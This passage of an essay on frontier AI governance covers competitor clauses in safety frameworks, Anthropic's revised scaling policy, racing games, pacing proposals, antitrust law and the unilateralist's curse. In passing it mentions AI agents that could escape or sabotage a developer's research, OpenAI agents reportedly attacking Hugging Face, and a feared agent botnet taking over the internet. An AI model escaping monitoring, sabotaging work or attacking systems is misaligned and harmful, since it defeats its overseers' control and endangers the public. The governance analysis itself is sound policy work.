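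Williams and colleagues call both patterns plausible but don't claim that either has happened. OpenAI did the opposite when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own safety standards, a decision it cites in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). So a company with a competitor clause doesn't have to use it, though OpenAI had other reasons to be careful after the incidents involving its own models.

### Five asbestos mines

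A court may reject the excuse that others were equally careless. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops mesothelioma, a cancer, after working at five asbestos mines, none of which protected him. Exposure at any two of them would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that it made no difference, since he would have become ill from working at the other four.

The usual legal test of causation asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Applied strictly, this test would clear all five mines, although together they plainly made the worker ill. Some legal systems therefore abandon it when several parties contribute to the same harm, and hold each of them liable. In the English case *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords relaxed the test for a related problem. Workers with mesothelioma could not prove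 which employer's asbestos had caused it, so the court allowed them to claim against employers that had wrongly and materially increased the risk.

The same reasoning might apply to AI developers if several models contribute to one person's injury, for example when someone uses them to make fake sexual images of her. Weakening an existing safeguard could worsen a developer's legal position, because adopting it showed that the developer had foreseen the danger. But employers have a well-established duty to protect their workers, whereas courts have yet to settle much of what AI developers owe to strangers. It may also be impossible to find out which models an attacker used. Williams and colleagues present liability as a real possibility but don't attempt a full legal analysis.

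When a clause requires public notice, a developer that announces it has weakened a safeguard and explains the danger gives future claimants useful evidence. Its lawyers may prefer it to say nothing. Regulators therefore have a reason to make notice compulsory, because otherwise the most honest developers would run the greatest legal risk.

### What European and Californian rules allow

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, allows some comparisons with other companies' models. Williams and colleagues read its sixth commitment as letting a developer take open models into account when deciding how well to protect its own weights from theft. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anybody can download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a developer may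 use the same reasoning to weaken safeguards against harmful behaviour or misuse.

Other parts of the Code leave less room for a developer to weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. METR quotes a measure that requires developers to define risk tiers by what a model can do. A rival's launch does not reduce what the developer's own model can do, so it should not move that model into a lower tier, although the Code also lets developers include risk estimates in their definitions. OpenAI's governance framework cites a provision under which the company may skip a regular update to its report on a model that is "similarly safe or safer". The comparison is with a model that has already passed as safe, so a rival's unprotected model would not qualify as the baseline.

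OpenAI also promises in that framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. If the company used the competitor clause in its older framework, it would presumably still have to keep this promise. California's SB 53 strengthens the promise by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But the law leaves them considerable freedom over what those frameworks contain, so a developer that wants to match its rivals' weaker safeguards could try to write that permission into its framework in advance.

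### A test for weakening a safeguard

A developer that wants to weaken a safeguard because of a rival should have to produce evidence, give public notice and set an end date.

The evidence should come from testing the rival's model directly, preferably by someone who doesn't profit from the result. Testers should check whether it can do the same dangerous things, and should try as hard to get past its safeguards as a determined attacker would. The developer should then estimate how many attackers would switch and what they could do with both models. It should measure the total increase in risk since a fixed date, including the effect of other developers' earlier reductions in safeguards. If the safeguard also prevents accidents or loss of control, the rival's weaker safeguard is no reason to reduce that protection. The developer should also have tried less drastic solutions, such as a filter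 that blocks fewer honest users or a private warning to the rival.

A developer that plans to weaken a safeguard because a rival's is weaker should announce the change before it takes effect, so that others can object or prepare. The notice should identify the safeguard, the rival's model, the evidence and the expected increase in risk, because a general statement that "the competitive landscape has changed" would not let anyone check the decision. If some details would help attackers, the developer can share those details only with an auditor.

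The end date keeps a temporary exception from becoming the new standard. The developer could restore the safeguard after 90 days unless it repeats the tests and publishes the results, and sooner if the rival improves its protection or the developer releases a more capable model. The developer's next model may be much more capable, and an old comparison would no longer justify the weaker safeguard, even if the rival's model has open weights and remains dangerous after the 90 days. An end date is useful only if the developer can restore the protection, so the test rules out publishing a model's weights or relaxing the security that prevents their theft.

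The existing rules meet parts of this test. OpenAI's clause requires confirmation and an announcement, but sets no end date. A model for one could be OpenAI's governance framework, which requires the company to record the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires a published comparison and a new risk report every three to six months. The company can therefore reconsider regularly, but a weaker safeguard would not expire automatically.

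Suppose a developer blocks a category of basic questions about software flaws, and independent testers find that a popular open model answers them equally well. The block then stops almost no attackers but frustrates thousands of security students. The developer could announce a 90-day trial in which it answers those questions and keeps watching for suspicious patterns, then check whether attacks have increased. The same reasoning would not justify ending its monitoring of the AI agents that work inside the company because a rival doesn't monitor its own, since the developer's agents could escape or sabotage its research whatever the rival does.

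## Making commitments that competitors may follow

A developer's good safeguards are more valuable because competitors can copy them. Suppose a safeguard removes 1 unit of risk from a developer's own model and would remove 1 unit from each of four rivals' models. If each rival has a 25% chance of adopting it because the developer did, the expected total reduction is 2 units, twice what the developer achieves alone.

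A developer can encourage rivals to be careful by setting an example, by promising to act in a certain way whatever they do, or by making a conditional commitment, which applies only if named rivals do the same. Setting an example requires no trust from others, but the developer can stop at any time. Staff, customers and legislators can plan around a promise. A conditional commitment also gives rivals a reason to be careful, because they get the developer's restraint in return.

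### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of one developer's good practice spreading to others.

| Date | New frameworks | Companies with one |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Rest of 2024 | Magic and Naver | 5 |
| By March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI (a draft) | 12 |

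A year later, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also put the number of companies with safety frameworks at 12, including Anthropic. They write that many of the others modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The documents do have the same basic structure.

The dates suggest that governments had at least as much influence as Anthropic's example. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Seven of the 11 followers published theirs around that deadline, and only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before Seoul. The resemblance between the documents is weak evidence of imitation, because METR helped develop the idea in 2023 and recommended it to the whole industry. Even the competitor clauses may come from METR, whose original proposal included one.

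Later adoptions will be even weaker evidence of imitation, because California, New York and the EU now have rules on such frameworks. Better evidence would be a company adopting an unusual detail of a rival's framework when no government or adviser had asked for it, or internal records showing why the company acted.

But the most important effect of the example may be the law. Williams and Freund say that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in all three places. Legislators find it easier to require something that several companies already do. A law based on one developer's example can therefore bind a rival that would never have followed it voluntarily. So far, though, legislators have mostly copied the duty to have a framework and follow it, which is much less demanding than the strongest safeguards the early frameworks promised.

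### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's original framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was also a promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". If a model was about to reach a new level of capability and the safeguards for that level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. An escape clause let Anthropic relax this commitment if rivals were less careful, but many people thought the promise was firm, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

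On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It kept its existing safeguards but no longer promised to pause. Some of the stronger safeguards it had planned for future models, including security good enough to stop most governments from stealing the weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that it faced a collective-action problem, because the total risk depends on every developer and one that stops alone may just hand the lead to less careful ones. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, but now promises weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs.

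The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. Its Appendix A contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
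| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it for a similar cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

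The policy defines a highly capable model as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that arrives when AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Until then, neither promise to delay applies. Both also lapse in the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Nor do they apply if Anthropic lacks strong evidence about any of the relevant competitors. If there are four and it has a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all four is only 24%, assuming independence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a commitment applies, but adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

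### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it at length. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that he has a close interest in the company, since he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky says he wanted such policies to push companies into doing difficult safety work, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says a large voluntary pause was never a main aim.

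Karnofsky thinks promises worked when the goal was ambitious but achievable, and worked badly when it was out of reach. Anthropic's old policy got many departments to cooperate on making its models harder to trick into helping with weapons, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But the company's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the required security by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. This gave the company a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. He also expects that a company that paused alone would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money.

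Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Other critics recall Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company, and say that people chose careers partly on that basis. Karnofsky replies that he always expected the policy to change fundamentally, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

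Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because a company using the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. But they also worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

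### When changed circumstances release a promisor

Almost everyone accepts that some changes release people from their promises. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, you may cancel because your child is ill, but not because you got a better invitation. If you do cancel for a good reason, you should call before your friend sets out, and you owe an apology even though you did nothing wrong.

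Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a country can invoke changed circumstances to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the country still has to do. It can't invoke a change that it caused by breaching its own obligations. These conditions stop countries from leaving a treaty just because it has become inconvenient. Companies could abandon their commitments for the same reason.

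Anthropic does not do very well by this standard. It foresaw careless rivals in 2023, when it wrote the first version of its escape clause. Its own launches helped intensify the competition it now cites. In both the February and July versions, it acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise because it expected circumstances to change. It has a better case on regulation. Karnofsky had hoped that governments would build strong regulation on these policies, but that mostly didn't happen, which may have changed what a lone pause could achieve.

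The purpose of a promise also matters. Anthropic made this one in order to protect the public, so insisting on a pause would make little sense if it would really leave the public less safe. A greater burden on Anthropic would not be reason enough to break the promise. But Anthropic itself decides whether a pause would make the public less safe, and it benefits from concluding that it would.

T. M. Scanlon's account of promising explains why the critics' complaint still holds even if the new policy is better. On his view, breaking a promise wrongs people because the promisor deliberately gave them an assurance they wanted and then let them down. Someone who joined Anthropic because it said it would pause has that complaint whether or not pausing is wise. The company could have reduced the complaint by announcing the change several months ahead and applying the old rules to models already in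 training. Instead, it published the new policy on the day it took effect, and its current rules still allow same-day changes.

It was better for Anthropic to withdraw a promise it did not expect to keep than to let people keep relying on it. But it should have made the limits of the promise much clearer in 2023. Other developers can avoid the same problem by stating at the start which events would release them from a commitment, who decides whether those events have happened, and how much notice they will give.

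### Two games with different answers

Whether a promise of restraint encourages rivals to show restraint too or just helps them get ahead depends on what each developer wants most. Suppose two developers each choose between care and racing, and rate the results from 1 to 4. The table shows one developer's ratings in two games, and the other developer's ratings are the same.

| | Stag hunt, rival careful | Stag hunt, rival races | Prisoner's dilemma, rival careful | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races |
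|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, each developer likes mutual care best but doesn't want to be careful alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so being careful is better when *p* is greater than one half. An unconditional promise to be careful can work well here, because a rival that believes it gets 4 by being careful too and only 3 by racing.

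In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer would most like to race while the other takes care. If *p* is the probability that the rival takes care, then care is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so racing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*. A developer that promises unconditionally to take care therefore lets its rival gain by racing. A conditional commitment can still help if both sides can check it and respond quickly, because if one developer races, the other soon will too. Each developer is then in effect choosing between mutual care, worth 3, and mutual racing, worth 2.

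The same developers can be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how dangerous they think racing is. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both come to believe that there is a 20% chance of a disaster whenever anyone races, and that a disaster would take 10 points from each of them. Every outcome that involves racing is then worth 2 points less on average. Mutual care is still worth 3, but racing alone falls to 2, mutual racing to 0 and care alone to −1. Care is now the better choice when *p* is greater than one half, as in the stag hunt.

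If only one of the two developers believes in the danger, the other will still race, and the worried developer does better by racing too (a payoff of 0 instead of −1). So evidence that convinces a rival of the danger may do more good than a promise. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, which would mean they prefer racing alone.

More rivals make cooperation harder in either game. If a developer benefits from being careful only when every rival is careful, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are is 53% with six rivals and 48% with seven. The games describe only what developers want. Developers still have a duty not to endanger strangers when being careful doesn't benefit them, although it is then harder to persuade them to fulfil it.

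### Trust, exposure and information

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, argues that cooperation is more likely when a developer trusts the others to be careful, gains a lot if everyone is careful, loses little if it alone is careful, gains little if it alone races, and suffers if everyone races. Each of these five conditions corresponds to a number in the games. For example, if being careful alone is worth 1.5 instead of 1 in the stag hunt, being careful makes sense for a developer if its rival has at least a one-in-three chance of doing the same. Governments could raise that payoff by buying from careful developers. The paper also recommends joint research on safety problems and more openness to outside scrutiny, which help developers trust each other.

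Openness about capabilities could have the opposite effect. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Teams also differ in enmity, *e*, which measures how much they mind losing. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

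Suppose two teams have full enmity, and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = *d*/*e*, where *d* is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity (1 in this case). A higher safety level would let the other team overtake it by taking more risk. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to about 67%. When both teams know the race is close, they cut safety sharply because a small cut could decide who wins.

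Extra teams also increase the danger in this model. When five teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk is 80%. Less enmity greatly reduces the danger. If there are only two such teams and enmity is *e* = 0.5, both choose full safety.

The model shows a downside to publishing capabilities, but it leaves out agreements and assumes that a single winner decides everything, so it doesn't show that real developers should hide their capabilities from everybody. Developers can build trust by sharing information about their safeguards, but if they share information about their capabilities, they may only learn how close the race is. They could reduce this downside by sending their capability scores to an independent body that announces only whether someone has crossed an agreed limit.

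### The pacing proposals of 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a mixture of these tools on September 12, 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the improvement of capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has started to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

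Amodei's first step is to set an example with an unconditional promise that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals do. The next is a conditional commitment among companies in democratic countries, which would agree on safety standards and limit how fast capabilities improve. The last is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about alignment from models that weak. He now believes an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

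Rival chief executives responded within hours. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) names Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among those who endorsed versions of the idea. These endorsements are weak evidence, because even a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would like everyone else to slow down. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators as well is stronger evidence, because it exposes the company to scrutiny.

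Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese development and preserve American dominance.

Jakub Pachocki made a more specific proposal in the November 22 essay that published OpenAI's perplexity figures. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman supported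 him, that he also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and challenge the safety arguments for them, and that he linked the idea to September's voluntary White House accord.

Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. IBTimes Australia adds that early coverage carried no response from other developers, and that Pachocki left open exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would check. Without these details, a rival that agreed would not have committed itself to much.

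Amodei's limits on the rate of progress and Pachocki's common limits would also affect competition differently. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability measure, its rival's scores 80, and both improve by 20 points a year. If both halve their pace, the gap remains 20 points, but the rival needs two years instead of one to reach the leader's current level. If both agree to stop at 110, the leader stops after six months and the rival catches up a year later. The leader therefore gives up more under a common limit than under a shared slowdown, which makes its offer to accept one more convincing but also makes it more likely to refuse or cheat.

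### Objections to pacing

Critics of Amodei's plan point out that it would suit his company. Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself. The American Conservative argues that the plan would create a cartel, because established companies can bear burdens that would put new ones out of business.

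This objection is much stronger against some versions of pacing than others. A limit on the rate of progress would protect a leader, as the example above shows, and expensive compliance rules would hurt small companies even if their models were harmless. A ceiling that applied only to the most capable models would not affect most new companies. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a good reason to have someone else set the limits, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

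Some of the industry's best-known opponents of restraint had made their arguments earlier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that AI is safer when widely available, because large institutions can then use it to check smaller bad actors. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in June 2025 that developers who want AI to be safe should work in the open, rather than work in secret and tell everybody it is safe. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would harm start-ups.

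Each of them had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to the racing developers, the administration wanted American companies to win, and Meta was releasing open models. Huang's demand for openness is compatible with pacing if outsiders can inspect the work. Zuckerberg's argument is more plausible for misuse, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers, than for a model that its own developer can't control.

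The objection about China depends on how far ahead American companies are. If Chinese developers are nine months behind and don't slow down, American companies can pause for at most nine months before losing their lead. They may have longer if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, because a pause would leave those developers with less to copy. But the length of the lead is uncertain, so an agreement should state when developers will review it.

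Even companies that sincerely want the agreement would be tempted to cheat. If the prisoner's dilemma ratings are treated as rewards for each quarter of a two-year agreement, a developer that complies earns 3 points in each of eight quarters, or 24 in total. A developer that cheats secretly earns 4 a quarter until the others find out and 2 a quarter afterwards. Its total is 20 if they find out after two quarters and 28 if they find out after six. A developer therefore gains by cheating if it can hide it for more than half of the agreement, or for less time if the resulting lead is permanent.

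Inspectors may be able to detect a huge training run from its use of chips and electricity, but they would find it harder to notice a better training method, or a model that stays below the limit on training to predict text and improves through later training. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf also doubts that evaluators can do much without legal power. He points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish banks severely. In the example above, a penalty of 5 points would make cheating unprofitable even if it went undiscovered for six quarters.

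### Competition law

Even honest developers may break the law if they agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors in the United States from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. American law gives some protection to companies that notify the government of joint research, but the firm thinks this covers pacing only partially. It recommends involving the government and possibly changing the law.

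Good intentions may be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not replace that decision with their own. A pacing agreement differs in that developers could still compete on price with their existing models, but it would rest on a similar claim that competition endangers the public.

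Judges and regulators have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969, the US government accused carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that meet to discuss common safety standards could similarly agree to do no more than the minimum.

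A developer can avoid much of this risk by acting alone. Competition law does not stop it from pausing, publishing its safeguards or matching a rival's, as Anthropic promises to do. A public conditional commitment is legally riskier, because rivals learn from it what they would get in return. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a company that prints newspaper inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to tell a competitor how the two companies could end a price war. A promise to pause if rivals do concerns safety rather than prices, but a cautious lawyer would still worry about it.

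Developers can also jointly ask Congress for a limit that binds all of them, since American law generally protects joint petitions to the government. Amodei wants such a limit too, and in a passage quoted in The American Conservative, he calls regulating every US frontier company the most effective way to pace development because it would include companies unwilling to cooperate. A legal limit would also solve the prisoner's dilemma more reliably than promises, as long as the penalty for racing is larger than the reward.

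Until there is such a law, the companies want permission to discuss joint limits with their competitors, and Miller reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to allow this. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse, but proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. A narrow waiver would be easier to defend than a general exemption. It could cover only training limits and the safety milestones for lifting them, exclude prices, customers and hiring, require government officials to attend the talks, and expire after a year unless Congress renews it.

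## Deciding who should have the final say

If frontier developers cannot lawfully agree on limits, each has to decide alone whether its model is safe enough to release. A dangerous capability then becomes available as soon as one company misjudges it. Even a company that judges well may have no right to decide for everyone who would bear the consequences.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several actors can each take a step alone, the most optimistic one takes it, so the step happens more often than it should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and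 destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse doesn't depend on greed, or even on a general tendency to be optimistic. Suppose *N* actors all want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the value of a step with an error that is as likely to be too low as too high. If the step is harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

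1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release safe, and judge independently, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the hope of profit doubles each developer's chance of error, the figure rises to 67%.

If four of the developers copy the leader, the chance falls to 10%, but when it happens, all five release. The table compares this with two kinds of joint decision that bind all five. The last column assumes that each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous.

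| How the five decide | Chance that an unsafe model comes out | Average number of unsafe releases | Chance that nobody releases a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each for itself | 41% | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| Four copy the leader | 10% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.04 | 0.9% |
| Unanimous approval | almost 0 | almost 0 | 41% |

When developers copy the leader, a mistake is less likely but leads to more unsafe releases, so the average number of unsafe releases stays the same. Copying reduces the risk of misuse if attackers need only one unsafe model, but it doesn't reduce the risk of accidents.

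Bostrom and colleagues discuss three remedies. The first is to share evidence and reasoning, but the evidence may be dangerous to spread, and people often still disagree after seeing it. The second is for each actor to become more cautious because others could act too. A developer would ask what it should believe if it alone thought the release safe. In one version of the model, where 1 is the typical size of an error, a lone actor should act on any positive estimate, but each of two actors should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. This remedy requires no contact with rivals, so it avoids the problem with competition law.

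The third remedy is to let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer can follow a law or the result of a vote while still believing it wrong. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting, although nobody would accept that rule. American microbiologists found a better procedure in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

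A vote among AI developers would probably be less reliable than the table indicates, because the developers use similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. If half of each developer's 10% chance of error comes from a blind spot they all share, a majority vote approves an unsafe model about 5% of the time instead of 0.9%.

### When deference is a mistake

Copying a leader makes sense only if the leader judges at least as well as its followers would and has no greater incentive to release. Copying also wastes what the followers know. A developer whose own testers have found a danger should send the evidence to the leader, and should not release its model just because the leader has released its own.

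A majority in favour of release also doesn't oblige a cautious developer to join in, because withholding its own model doesn't prevent rivals from releasing theirs. But if only one company had a model that could repair the software of every hospital, its refusal would deprive everyone of that benefit. The unilateralist's curse would then work in reverse, with the most pessimistic actor deciding. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the veto of a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

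Developers may also be the wrong group to vote. Five developers who have each spent billions on frontier models are not a fair sample of informed opinion, because anyone who thought such models too dangerous to build is excluded from the vote. The people the release would affect have no vote either.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, is a harder case. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so deferring to the group would have kept them secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises the concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that where other pressures already make people too reluctant to act,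 the curse may partly offset those pressures.

For AI, this reply supports treating launches and warnings differently. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to launch, so they need no extra encouragement to act alone. Employees who warn the public could lose their jobs and sometimes their shares, which suggests that too few speak out.

### Who chose Glasswing's members

Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview to repair their software before wider release. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic gave access to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and said on June 2 that it had added another 150 organisations. No outside body had agreed to the criteria, and organisations that Anthropic left out could not appeal to an independent body.

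Different reasonable criteria produce different lists of partners. If the aim is to protect the most people, the makers of browsers and operating systems should come first. If it is to help those least able to protect themselves, a regional hospital or a small water company has a better claim than a bank with hundreds of security engineers. Choosing partners the company already trusts is quicker and reduces leaks, but it favours well-connected organisations.

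Foreign governments make the choice more political. An American company naturally thinks first of the defenders who protect its own customers, while someone in Kenya might want their government's cybersecurity agency to have the model. But a government can use the same model to break into its opponents' computers. Anthropic would have to decide whether to trust each government, including some whose elections are in dispute, and nobody has given it that authority.

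The best defence of Anthropic is that no public body was ready to decide what to do with the model. The company had to act, and waiting for a legitimate procedure would have left dangerous flaws unrepaired. President Trump did not sign an order on the subject until June 2, eight weeks after Glasswing began. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release.

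This defence justifies Anthropic's decision to act, but not how it chose. The company could have published its criteria, explained its rejections, and let a panel with members from hospitals and consumer groups review the list. The defence also weakens as public procedures appear, although the American one has a similar fault. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework behind his order, which the government had kept confidential. Voters can remove a government, unlike a company's managers, but they need to see the procedure to judge it.

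### What the public can claim

People who would bear a risk without consenting to it have a claim to influence how much of it a company may impose. This doesn't require a referendum on every model. Most voters cannot assess a model's test results, and explaining a dangerous finding to all of them could help attackers. It is more reasonable for voters to decide how much risk is acceptable and for experts to check whether a particular release stays within that limit.

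Surveys give some idea of what the public wants, though not on particular releases. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Pew Research Center found that about six in ten had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. Opinion was more evenly divided in a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, which Bommasani and colleagues cite: 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI, and 38% were optimistic or excited. Overall, the surveys show clearer support for outside rules than for any particular authority, but they all predate the incidents of 2026.

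Other dangerous industries already have public limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should be considered intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. In the earlier example with invented figures, the company's calculation favoured its cautious option, access for screened researchers, which carried a 0.5% chance of an attack that would kill 50,000. That chance is 25 times the British limit, and the attack would kill a thousand times as many people as the accident the limit describes. The limit was not meant for deliberate attacks or for products that save lives, so it would not settle whether screened access is acceptable. But the comparison shows how far a company's private calculation can depart from a public standard.

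### Who can stop a release and who only sees it

The available checks differ in two ways that matter here: whether they can stop a decision, and how many competitors they cover.

| Check | Can it stop a release? | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A company's board or trust | Yes, a board can, and a trust can replace directors | One company |
| Staff | Only by refusing to work or persuading others | Companies where enough staff object |
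| Embedded outside evaluators | No, they see and report | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise |
| White House accord | Not directly, since auditors report to the company's board | Six signatories |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | They mainly require disclosure, reports or audits | Developers that meet each law's conditions |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | All providers of the most capable models on the EU market |

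A board's legal power is less effective if the staff won't accept its decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. If Anthropic's trust replaced the company's directors, it too would need the staff to follow the new board.

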